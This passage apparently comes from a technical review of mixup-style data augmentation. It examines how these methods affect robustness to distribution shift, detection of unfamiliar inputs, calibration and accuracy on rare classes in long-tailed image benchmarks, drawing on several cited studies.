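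The ultrasound dataset is also smaller than its frame count suggests. Its 3,119 frames come from 195 videos, about 16 per video, so it has far fewer patients than images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues leave validation in real clinics to future work. They cite a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, fewer than 6% of which had tested their systems on external data.

### New browsers and new attack tools

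Network security has the same coverage problem, and attackers also keep changing their tools. In *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, Yan, Lang and Li (2026) say that training data cannot feasibly include every type of traffic. Their detectors mostly classify a connection from the lengths and timing of its packets. The training data can make this misleadingly easy. In one widely used dataset, searching for packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes in a row finds 88.6% of the botnet traffic, and 93.3% of the alarms are correct. On a real network, a single lost packet would break that pattern.

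They compared ordinary mixup with a method that shifts and alters some packets to imitate network conditions, and uses mixup for pairs of connections with different labels. For pairs with the same label, the method joins the slow trend of one packet sequence to the rapid fluctuations of the other. The trend is more likely than the fluctuations to stay the same when the network changes, so the detector should learn to rely on it.

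In one test, the detectors trained on harmless traffic from Firefox and attacks made with one tool, then were tested on traffic from Chrome and attacks made with two other tools. The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. Mixup raised the score of a general-purpose transformer from 0.74 to 0.80 but lowered that of TMWF, a specialised traffic classifier, from 0.83 to 0.77. The combined method raised both, to 0.90 and 0.91.

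They also trained on one day's traffic from a real network and tested on traffic from a later day. For Whisper, a detector that analyses frequencies, the combined method raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.63 and halved the false-positive rate, while mixup barely changed the score. Most other detectors gained much less.

The combined method often did worse on traffic like that in training. For an LSTM, a network that reads packets in order, the false-positive rate on familiar Firefox traffic rose from 0.02% to 0.37%. With a million harmless connections a day, that means 3,700 false alarms instead of 200. Yan and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for an alarm, but this can cancel the benefit. On the unfamiliar Chrome traffic, the LSTM caught slightly more attacks without augmentation than with it at false-positive rates below about 0.1%, as did the transformer below about 0.5%.

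## Does mixing help or hinder the detection of unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest detector flags an input as unfamiliar when the model's confidence is low. Mixup lowers confidence on both known and unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't necessarily help the detector, which relies on the difference in confidence between them.

### When lower confidence helps

Suppose confidence on known inputs follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_k$, and confidence on unfamiliar inputs follows one with mean $\mu_u$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. (This is an approximation, since confidence can't exceed 100%.) The overlap of the two curves then determines the AUROC:

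$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_k - \mu_u}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table shows how different drops in confidence change the result:

| Effect of mixing | Known, mean | Unfamiliar, mean | Standard deviation | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 87.1% |
| Unfamiliar inputs drop more | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 98.3% |
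| Both drop by 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 87.1% |
| Known inputs drop more | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 66.4% |
| Both drop, gap and spread halve | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.025 | 87.1% |

Confidence on unfamiliar inputs falls in every case, but detection improves only when it falls by more than confidence on known inputs does. A narrower range of scores does not worsen detection as long as the gap between the mean scores for known and unfamiliar inputs shrinks no faster than the spread.

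If mixing lowers the scores of known and unfamiliar inputs equally, a fixed threshold can make detection appear to improve. Before mixing, a threshold of 0.80 accepts about 95% of the known inputs and half of the unfamiliar ones. After both mean scores drop by 0.15, the same threshold rejects almost every unfamiliar input, but also 92% of the known ones. An engineer who changes the training method therefore has to set the threshold again.

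### Opposite results for mixup

The original study of mixup and calibration found that mixup helped detection. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16 on STL-10, then tested it on photographs of other classes from ImageNet and on random noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. With confidence as the detector, the AUROC was:

| Method | Unseen classes | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
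| Standard training | 80.57% | 73.28% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.28% | 95.93% |
| Standard training, temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Dropout at test time | 78.93% | 70.57% |

The last method switches off random units in the network and averages ten predictions.

Mixup gained nearly 23 points on noise but less than 3 on photographs. The gain on photographs matters more for most applications, because cameras often record objects outside the training classes but rarely produce pure noise.

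The figures for temperature scaling are hard to believe. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain that scaling lowers confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, making them harder to tell apart. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling changes little. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling slightly raised the AUROC for unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes, from 88.03% to 88.09% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.02% to 77.14% on ImageNet. Mixup's advantage over standard training is therefore better evidence that it helps detection than its much larger advantage over temperature scaling.

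Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about mixup in *RegMixup*. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and used three other datasets as unfamiliar inputs. They also tested RegMixup, their variant of mixup that keeps unmixed images in training.

| Measure | Standard | Mixup | RegMixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 96.14% | 97.01% | 97.46% |
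| Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | 76.60% | 81.68% | 83.13% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 88.61% | 83.17% | 89.63% |
| AUROC, SVHN | 96.00% | 87.53% | 96.72% |
| AUROC, Tiny-ImageNet | 86.44% | 84.02% | 90.19% |

Mixup made the network more accurate on clean and corrupted images but worse at detecting inputs from all three unfamiliar datasets. On SVHN, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 4% to more than 12%.

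### Why the two studies disagree

The strength of mixing probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Pinto and colleagues used a smaller $\alpha$ for ordinary mixup than the 0.4 in the STL-10 experiment, so their network trained on weaker blends on average, yet it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The choice of detector is also unlikely to explain why the studies disagree. Thulasidasan and colleagues used confidence, while Pinto and colleagues explain their result in terms of the entropy of the predictions, but both measures are computed from the predicted probabilities. The absence of clean images cannot explain the disagreement either, since ordinary mixup trains only on blends in both studies.

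The data and the networks differ much more. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and standard training on it left plenty of room for improvement, whereas the wide network on CIFAR-10 already separated house numbers from its own classes 96% of the time. Mixup also made that network underconfident on CIFAR-10 (its fitted temperature was 0.73). Its confidence on known images had therefore dropped further than calibration required, which can hurt detection. Nobody has varied the dataset and the network separately, though, so this explanation is only plausible.

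Pinto and colleagues looked for the cause by blending 1,000 pairs of images from different classes at 20 mixing weights each. The standard network's predictions had low entropy for all blends, even half-and-half ones. The mixup network's predictions had higher entropy at almost every weight, even when one image dominated the blend. With RegMixup, entropy was low for nearly unmixed images and high for more even blends.

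One explanation for mixup's high entropy is that training never includes an unmixed image with a one-class label. This is true, but many blends are nearly unmixed. With $\alpha = 0.2$, about 42% of blends contain at least 99% of one image, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ about 28% do. A lack of nearly clean examples can't be the only reason for the network's high entropy on clean images. The network may fail to tell a light blend from a clean image and learn a compromise between their labels.

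RegMixup's improvement also has two possible causes. It adds clean images back to training, and its blends are much closer to half and half. Pinto and colleagues argue that these blends resemble unfamiliar images and teach the network to spread its probability across classes when it sees such images, while the clean images keep confidence high on known inputs. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show how much each change contributes.

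### Accuracy and detection in 56 networks

A much larger comparison suggests that mixup's poor result on CIFAR-10 is not an isolated case. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet in different ways. It tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from objects closely related to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

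In this comparison, detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with classifier accuracy only up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier also detects unfamiliar inputs better.

The rise says little about ordinary training, because most of the less accurate networks had trained on adversarial attacks. The strongest attacks left accuracy at 54.55% and average AUROC at 70.62%. The decline is so weak on average that accuracy alone is almost useless for predicting detection. Individual recipes had much larger effects:

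| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 75.90% | 3.50% | 88.90% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 1.88% | 89.72% |
| RegMixup | 76.69% | 2.94% | 88.14% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43% | 1.49% | 88.07% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18% | 2.19% | 87.29% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 20.40% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.79% | 79.65% |
| TorchVision's newer recipe | 80.92% | 41.27% | 74.33% |

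The standard network in the table comes from the adversarial series, with the attack strength set to zero. TorchVision's recipe combines mixup and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the network's weights.

Mixup and AugMix reached almost the same accuracy, but AugMix's average AUROC was 5.6 points higher. The methods that blend labels did worst, except for RegMixup, which also trains on clean images with one-class labels. PixMix keeps the original label, and its AUROC was within two points of standard training. This pattern suggests that blending labels is part of the problem, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the methods also differ in their images and training length, and each result comes from a single trained network.

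Across all augmentation methods, Krumpl and colleagues found little or no correlation between calibration and detection, so the pattern in the table does not show that poor calibration causes poor detection. Another recipe, from the timm library, had an ECE of only 2.97% but an AUROC of 83.47%, slightly below mixup's. Fitting a temperature to the mixup network could repair its ECE without bringing its AUROC back to the standard level.

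Features in the networks' last hidden layer became progressively more compressed from standard training through mixup and CutMix to TorchVision's recipe. They varied less, and more of them were close to zero. Each image's highest raw score also fell within a narrower range, and the scores of known and unfamiliar images overlapped more. This overlap harms detection, whereas narrowing alone would leave the AUROC unchanged. Compression could explain the overlap if the network discards features that would distinguish an unfamiliar object but aren't needed to separate its own classes.

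### Which detectors cope with mixing

Post-hoc detectors use different parts of a network, so the same change in training can ruin one and hardly affect another. Three detectors in the study show the range:

- Confidence uses only the final probabilities.
- KNN measures how far an image's features in the last hidden layer are from those of the nearest training images.
- GRAM compares statistics of the features in many layers, from early to late, with those of the training images.

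Krumpl and colleagues tested how well each detector separated unfamiliar images from known images that the network had classified correctly, and from known images it had misclassified. The figures summarise all 56 networks:

| Detector | Correct vs unfamiliar | Misclassified vs unfamiliar | Correct vs misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
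| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

Confidence is a good measure for detecting the network's own mistakes, so it often fails to separate difficult known images from unfamiliar ones. GRAM is no use for detecting mistakes, but it separates difficult known images from unfamiliar ones just as well as it separates easy ones. A system that needs to detect both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs may need two scores. This difference between the scores matters even more if the difficult images come mainly from rare classes.

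Some detectors work best with the standard network that researchers usually develop them on. ReAct, for example, clips unusually high activations in the last hidden layer because unfamiliar images often cause them in a standard network. Mixing changes those activations, so clipping may no longer remove what made unfamiliar images look familiar. SCALE, which also adjusts activations, had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied widely with the training method. GRAM came second and was more consistent, with an average AUROC across the networks 1.74 points below its score on the original ResNet-50.

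Krumpl and colleagues also estimated that the kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the combination of training method and detector for 21%, the training method alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. Whether mixup helps or harms detection therefore depends on the detector and the test images. For networks trained with strong mixing, the researchers recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM.

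The advice about GRAM needs a check on the software, though, because different implementations can evidently give very different results. Zhang and colleagues found GRAM one of the weakest detectors on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 61.70% on the harder test sets and 79.71% on the easier ones. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which they say follows the original method and includes the intermediate layers.

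A detector that works well on one network can also do poorly on another. Zhang and colleagues found that two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, detected unfamiliar inputs no better than ResNet-50 despite being about 5 points more accurate. ReAct and ASH, another detector that adjusts activations, did much worse on the transformers. A classifier built on DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, did better than a conventionally trained network of the same design in every detection test. So the limit seen in some accurate networks does not apply to all of them, and the mixing results for ResNet-50 need to be confirmed on pretrained models.

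### AugMix, PixMix and RegMixup in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues also tested several augmentation methods in OpenOOD v1.5, and their results are more favourable to mixing. The table gives the AUROC on near test sets, which are harder for detectors, and then on far ones. ASH removes the smaller activations in the last layer and rescales the rest. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes.

| Training | ImageNet, confidence | ImageNet, ASH | ImageNet-200, confidence | ImageNet-200, ASH |
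| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.0 / 85.2 | 78.2 / 95.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.4 / 93.9 |
| AugMix | 77.5 / 86.7 | 82.2 / 96.1 | 83.5 / 90.7 | 82.9 / 94.7 |
| PixMix | 76.9 / 85.6 | 78.9 / 92.2 | 82.2 / 90.2 | 81.4 / 95.0 |
| RegMixup | 77.0 / 86.3 | 78.5 / 95.4 | 84.1 / 90.8 | 79.4 / 92.7 |

AugMix was the only one of the three methods that improved on standard training in all eight comparisons. On ImageNet, combining it with ASH raised the AUROC on the near sets by 4 points, to the best score in the benchmark. PixMix improved confidence-based detection on ImageNet but lowered ASH's AUROC on the far sets by 3.6 points. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup was the best method when confidence was used for detection and the worst when ASH was used.

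The AugMix result agrees with the one from Krumpl and colleagues, but the two are probably not independent, because both groups seem to have tested the same trained networks. Zhang and colleagues used published networks for ImageNet where they could. The AugMix accuracy on ImageNet is 77.63% in both studies, and the PixMix and RegMixup accuracies match to within 0.01 points.

That AugMix network had also trained for 180 epochs, so longer training may account for some of its gain. For ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained the networks themselves, usually for 100 epochs, and repeated each run three times. In those runs, AugMix's advantage on the near sets was only 0.15 points with confidence and 0.49 with ASH. The evidence supports a small benefit from AugMix, or at least no harm, more firmly than a gain of 4 points.

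Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps because it stops networks from relying on features that match a label only by chance, such as fine high-frequency patterns. An unfamiliar image with the same pattern would then be less likely to activate the network. They did not test this explanation, and it can't hold for augmentation in general, since mixup and CutMix also provide varied images.

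### Invariance and detection

AugMix's purpose conflicts with one possible use of a detector. If AugMix's consistency loss worked perfectly, then for a distortion $t$ and any detector score $S$ that uses only the prediction $f$,

$$S(f(t(x))) = S(f(x))$$

Original and distorted photographs would have identical scores, so the detector would separate them no better than a coin toss.

A network trained with AugMix may keep classifying correctly while the images get worse, and the detector gives no warning until the distortion is too severe for the network to classify them. This is desirable if the photograph shows a blurred dog that the network still recognises, but it is a problem if the operator wants to know that a lens is dirty or a camera is failing. Detectors such as GRAM might still flag these images, because AugMix applies its consistency loss only to the final prediction and earlier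 layers can keep traces of the distortion.

Invariance can also make unfamiliar classes harder to detect. If a network learns to ignore colour, it will be less able to flag an unknown bird that differs from a known species only in colour. Whether a distortion is safe therefore depends on the classes that might appear after deployment as well as those in training.

Zhang and colleagues include a full-spectrum test, in which distorted images of known classes count as known. The known images are 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50,000 shifted images: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, 10,000 from ImageNetV2 and 30,000 renditions from ImageNet-R.

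With confidence as the detector, the AUROC on the near sets fell by about 15 points for every method:

| Training | Ordinary known images | All known images | Shifted known images alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 63.1% | 50.2% |
| PixMix | 76.9% | 62.5% | 49.6% |
| RegMixup | 77.0% | 61.3% | 47.2% |

The last column follows from the other two because the AUROC for all known images is their average, weighted by the number of images in each group. For standard training, this gives $(45 \times 76.02 + 50 \times 47.1)/95 = 60.8$.

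Slightly more than half the time, the standard network was more confident about an unfamiliar object than about a shifted image of a known class. AugMix raised this confidence-based detection from just below chance to chance level. Training with AugMix makes predictions more stable under mild distortions, but most of the shifted images are renditions, which its operations hardly imitate.

Better detectors gained more from AugMix. With SHE, which compares an image's features with stored patterns from the training data, AugMix raised the AUROC on the near sets from 61.21% to 69.66% but barely changed it on the far sets (83.06%, compared with 83.04% without AugMix). With GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, AugMix lowered the AUROC on the far sets from 83.49% to 81.29%, and PixMix lowered it to 70.00%. So even when invariance helps on the test, augmentation doesn't reliably improve detection.

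### Training on corrupted images as outliers

The compounded corruptions method, from 2022, applies several corruptions to a training image and trains the network to treat the heavily corrupted result as an outlier. With AugMix, by contrast, a distorted image of a fox would keep the label "fox".

The two approaches can coexist if mildly distorted images keep their label and severely distorted ones lose it. But someone has to choose the boundary, and a real photograph can easily fall on the wrong side. If people can still recognise a fox in a badly degraded photograph, flagging it counts as an error in the full-spectrum test. The same flag may be correct for a system that should stop whenever its images become unreliable.

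Training on outliers is also limited because no set of examples can represent everything unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues tested this with outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about extra images from other classes. On ImageNet-200, using images from the remaining 800 ImageNet classes raised the AUROC on the near sets from 83.34% to 84.84% but lowered it on the far sets from 90.13% to 89.02%. On CIFAR-100, where the extra images resembled one of the near sets, the AUROC on the near sets rose by 8 points.

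Training on heavily corrupted photographs may likewise lead a network to flag corruption more than unknown objects. A test needs both sharp photographs of new classes and degraded photographs of known ones to distinguish the two responses. If an operator needs warnings about both problems, a separate image-quality check could report a dirty lens while the classifier still recognises a fox in the picture.

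## Do rare classes share the benefit?

Most results for mixup and AugMix come from balanced datasets, where every class has the same number of training images. With skewed labels, a method can raise average accuracy while accuracy on rare classes stays the same or falls. Mixup also affects common and rare classes differently, because it draws both images in each blend from the same skewed dataset.

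### What random mixing does to skewed labels

On average, mixup shrinks each label towards the mean label, which in a skewed dataset puts most of its weight on the common classes. Suppose dogs, cats and foxes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the training data, and the main image in each mix has an average weight of 0.75. The average target for "dog" on a dog image is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.975, while the average target for "fox" on a fox image is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.7525.

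| Main image | Target for dog | Target for cat | Target for fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.975 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| Cat | 0.225 | 0.7725 | 0.0025 |
| Fox | 0.225 | 0.0225 | 0.7525 |

The fox label loses almost 0.25, and 0.225 of that goes to "dog".

These numbers describe the training targets. The trained network's predictions can differ from them because the network can learn to link the "dog" part of a label to the dog visible in the blended image.

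The difference between the targets is also smaller when no class dominates. In CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the largest class has 4.6% of the images, so with $\alpha = 1$ the average targets are 0.762 for the largest class and 0.750 for the smallest. But about 81% of the weight that each label loses still goes to the 35 classes with more than 100 images, and only about 3% goes to the 30 classes with fewer than 20.

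Mixup doesn't correct the skew either. *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective* (Xu, Chai and Yuan, 2021) proves that class shares stay the same if each blend is counted towards the class of its heavier image. Both images are drawn at random from the training set, and mixup picks their weights without regard to class, so the heavier image is also a random draw. If 1% of the training images show foxes, the heavier image is a fox in 1% of the blends.

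Most of the new variety therefore benefits common classes. In the example, 81% of pairs combine two dogs, and fewer than 2% include a fox. A fox is paired with a dog 90% of the time, and only one pair in 10,000 combines two foxes. Mixup therefore gives the network very little training in telling a fox from anything other than a dog.

### Learning features and learning the classifier

Skewed data affects both the layers that extract features and the last layer, which turns those features into class scores. Zhong, Cui and colleagues tested mixup on each part separately in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021). They trained the whole network on skewed data, then kept the features fixed and adjusted only the last layer, using batches in which all classes were equally likely. They either retrained that layer's weights or rescaled the existing ones with one number per class.

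They used ImageNet-LT, a skewed subset of ImageNet with 115,800 images and between 5 and 1,280 per class. The results for ResNet-50 with $\alpha = 0.2$ were:

| Mixup used for | Retrained layer, accuracy | Retrained layer, ECE | Rescaled layer, accuracy | Rescaled layer, ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither part | 50.3% | 8.97% | 51.2% | 4.89% |
| Features | 51.7% | 5.62% | 52.0% | 2.23% |
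| Last layer | 50.2% | 3.32% | 51.0% | 5.01% |
| Both | 51.6% | 3.13% | 52.0% | 8.04% |

Mixup improved accuracy when the network was learning features, but not when it was adjusting the last layer. In this second stage, mixup improved calibration for the retrained layer and worsened it for the rescaled one whenever the features had also come from mixup.

Without the balanced second stage, mixup barely changed accuracy (45.7% without mixup, 45.5% with it) but lowered the ECE from 13.7% to 8.0%. So mixup can produce better features, but the network may not classify more accurately until another step corrects the last layer's bias toward common classes.

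Accuracy by class size shows how far rare classes shared the gain from better features. Common classes here have more than 100 training images, and rare ones fewer than 20:

| Last layer | Common | Medium | Rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 62.5% | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| Retrained, features from mixup | 63.9% | 49.1% | 30.2% |
| Rescaled | 61.8% | 48.6% | 33.5% |
| Rescaled, features from mixup | 62.9% | 49.8% | 31.6% |

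Mixup raised ResNet-50's accuracy on rare classes by 0.7 points when the last layer was retrained, but lowered it by 1.9 when the layer was rescaled. Deeper networks did better. With retraining, rare-class accuracy rose by 1.6 points for 101 layers and 2.2 for 152, and with rescaling it rose by 0.3 for 101 layers. Zhong and colleagues suggest that mixup may favour rare classes because it made the last layer's weights larger for them and smaller for common classes. However, the loss with the rescaled ResNet-50 shows that larger weights don't guarantee better accuracy.

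### Softer labels for common classes

Their full method, MiSLAS, uses mixup only for learning features. For the last layer it uses label-aware smoothing, which softens labels more for larger classes. An image from class $y$ gets a target of $1 - \varepsilon_y$ for its own class, and the other classes share $\varepsilon_y$ equally. If the class has $N_y$ images, the largest $N_1$ and the smallest $N_K$, the amount of smoothing is

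$$\varepsilon_y = \varepsilon_K + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_K)\,\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{N_y - N_K}{N_1 - N_K}\right)$$

On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, they set $\varepsilon_1 = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon_K = 0.1$, which gives these targets:

| Images in the class | Smoothing | Target for the true class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
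| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Mixup did the opposite in the dog and fox example, where it gave the rarest class the softest label. The reasoning is that a network trained on skewed data gives common classes scores that are too high, so their labels need the most softening.

On this dataset, a 32-layer residual network trained with MiSLAS reached 47.0% accuracy and an ECE of 4.8%. Mixup followed by a retrained layer gave 45.1% and 13.8%, and mixup followed by a rescaled layer gave 44.2% and 22.5%. Much of the improvement in calibration came from smoothing. When Zhong and colleagues replaced smoothing with a loss that gives rare classes more weight but keeps one-class labels, accuracy fell to 44.3% and the ECE rose to 20.2%. MiSLAS also updates the network's batch normalisation statistics for the balanced batches, which added 1.1 points of accuracy in one test.

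These comparisons leave out temperature scaling, so they don't show how much of the ECE a single fitted temperature would have removed. Fitting one is harder on skewed data. If the held-out images have the same skew, the temperature will suit common classes. Holding out even one image from a class with five images also removes a fifth of that class's training data.

### Plain mixup under extreme imbalance

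The effect can be worse when the skew is stronger. Yoon, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Mix from Failure*, trained networks on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 200, where the smallest class has two or three training images. The standard network assigned fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test images to the 20 rarest classes, although 2,000 belonged to them. The network trained with mixup assigned fewer than 100 to the 30 rarest classes, which had 3,000 test images. Mixup improved accuracy on common classes but increased the number of rare classes that the network almost never predicted.

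An example with points on a plane illustrates the cause. Two large classes have 1,000 points each, and next to each is a small class with 50. In about 91% of random pairs, both points come from the large classes. The few blends that include a small class often pair it with the distant large class instead of its neighbour, so they do little to help the classifier place the boundary with the neighbour. Mixup shrank the regions that the classifier assigned to the small classes, but it still helped when the imbalance was milder.

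Xu and colleagues measured average accuracy at the same imbalance factor and found that mixup raised it slightly, from 34.6% to 35.0%. The two results are compatible, because gains on common classes can outweigh losses on rare ones even when the test set is balanced.

Yoon and colleagues also added mixup to a network trained with balanced softmax, a loss that adjusts the network's scores for how common each class is. Accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100-LT and from 50.6% to 46.8% on ImageNet-LT. The loss used on the blended images, rather than mixup itself, may explain these drops. In their own method, Yoon and colleagues apply balanced softmax only to the original images and use ordinary cross-entropy for the blends. If they did the same in this test, random blends would have pulled the network back towards common classes.

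Xu and colleagues use a corrected loss for the blends too. With it, mixup raised accuracy from 38.8% to 41.2% at the same imbalance factor. Mixup therefore doesn't always amplify bias, but it probably does when the loss for the blends doesn't counteract their skew.

### Changing the labels or the partners

Remix, a method from 2020, blends images as mixup does but shifts the label towards the rarer class when the other class has many more images. If foxes are the rarer class, a blend of 60% fox and 40% dog can get the label "fox" alone. The network then learns to label images "fox" even when they contain a lot of dog, which moves the boundary between the classes towards dogs. But the label no longer matches the image, and on balanced data that match protected mixup from the worst effects of soft labels.

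Yoon and colleagues use a gradual version of the same idea. If an image with weight $\lambda$ comes from a class with $n_1$ examples and its partner from one with $n_2$, the first image's share of the label is

$$\lambda_y = t\lambda + (1-t)\,\frac{n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The number $t$ controls how closely the label matches the proportions in the blended image. For example, suppose an image is 60% dog and 40% fox, and the dog class has 500 images while the fox class has 5. With $t = 0.5$, the label gives "dog" a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 5/505 = 0.305 and "fox" a weight of 0.695.

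UniMix, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes both the images and the labels, so the two still match. It shifts the most likely mixing weights so that the rarer class dominates. If dogs make up 90% of the training images and foxes 1%, the dog's most likely weight in a blend of the two is close to 0.01/(0.90 + 0.01), or about 1.1%, so many of these blends are fox photographs with a faint trace of dog.

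UniMix also picks the second image from class $k$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_k^{\tau}$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training data. With $\tau = 1$ the draw is as skewed as the data. With $\tau = 0$ all classes are equally likely, and with $\tau = -1$ about 89% of the second images in the example would be foxes. The best setting was $\tau = -1$ on CIFAR-10-LT and $\tau = 0$ on CIFAR-100-LT. Xu and colleagues suspect that on the harder dataset the common classes need extra training too.

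Neither method accounts for which classes look alike. On skewed CIFAR-10, a network tends to misclassify trucks as cars and ships as planes, so blending a truck with a frog does little to correct its main errors. Yoon and colleagues' confusion-pairing mixup records each training mistake as a pair of the true class and the predicted one. Later in training, it picks a true class, with all classes equally likely, and then a partner class according to how often the network has confused the two.

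On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 200, accuracy was:

| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Balanced softmax | 38.0% |
| With random mixup | 36.5% |
| With random pairs and shifted labels | 37.2% |
| With confused pairs | 41.3% |
| With confused pairs and shifted labels | 40.3% |
| Full method | 43.6% |

The full method also includes another mixup term and a final round of training on balanced batches. Shifting the labels helped with random pairs but not with pairs of commonly confused classes. Yoon and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the choice of pairs, but their sampling also shows rare classes far more often. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of pairing similar classes from that of balancing the data. A test with balanced sampling and random partners would separate the two.

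Training mistakes are also an imperfect record of which classes a network confuses, because the network can memorise the few images of a rare class and then make no mistakes on them. Yoon and colleagues therefore collect pairs from the start of training but use them only later.

*Data Augmentation by Selecting Mixed Classes Considering Distance Between Classes* (Fujii, Kozuka and colleagues, 2022) chooses which classes to mix by comparing the average predictions for each class. If accuracy on a class improves from one epoch to the next, the method adds more partner classes. If accuracy falls, it uses fewer and switches between near and distant classes. It can be combined with UniMix. On balanced CIFAR-100, it changed mixup's accuracy by −0.6 points with one network and +0.4 with another, so pairing by distance doesn't reliably improve accuracy on its own.

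### Correcting the scores for class shares

Another approach leaves mixup unchanged and corrects the network's scores. If most training images show dogs, for example, the network learns to favor "dog" when an image is unclear. If all classes are equally common after deployment, one can remove this bias by dividing each predicted probability by the class's share of the training data and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Subtracting the logarithm of that share from the class's raw score has the same effect.

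The correction needs accurate probabilities. Suppose dogs make up 99% of the training data and foxes 1%, and 10% of pictures like the one in question show foxes:

| Network | Dog, before | Fox, before | Fox, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 90% | 10% | 92% |
| Overconfident | 99.5% | 0.5% | 33% |

The calibrated network correctly changes its answer to "fox", while the overconfident one still answers "dog". Calibration therefore affects accuracy here.

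Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, use this as a reason to add mixup. They train three classifiers on CIFAR-100-LT. One keeps the training data's bias towards common classes, another treats all classes equally, and the third has an equally strong bias towards rare classes. Averaging their raw scores cancels the biases. They prove that this average is the best possible rule for a balanced test set if each classifier has learned the true class probabilities of the training data, which requires calibration but isn't guaranteed by it.

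Mixup suits this method because it leaves the class shares unchanged, which Xu and colleagues had treated as a weakness. The correction uses the class shares of the original data, which would be wrong if a sampler favoured rare classes. With $\alpha = 0.4$, mixup lowered the ECE of the combined classifiers from 17.6% to 4.9% and raised accuracy from 49.2% to 52.0%.

### The gains on one benchmark

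Most of these methods have results for a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. The gain is relative to standard training as given in the same paper:

| Training | Accuracy | Gain, points | ECE | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixup | 39.5% | 1.2 | 32.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Remix | 41.9% | 3.6 | 33.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| UniMix | 41.5% | 3.1 | 27.1% | Xu and colleagues |
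| Score correction | 43.5% | 5.2 | 24.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| UniMix and score correction | 45.5% | 7.1 | 23.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| MiSLAS | 47.0% | 8.6 | 4.8% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Confusion-pairing mixup | 48.2% | 9.9 | – | Yoon and colleagues |
| Balanced product of experts | 52.0% | 13.2 | 4.9% | Sanchez Aimar and colleagues |

Correcting the scores without mixing gained more than mixup, Remix or UniMix alone. After correction, ordinary mixup added 1.0 point and UniMix 1.9, so the choice between them made less difference. The balanced product of experts combines three classifiers, which gives it an advantage in size. A single classifier with mixup and a similar correction reached 47.0%, the same as MiSLAS.

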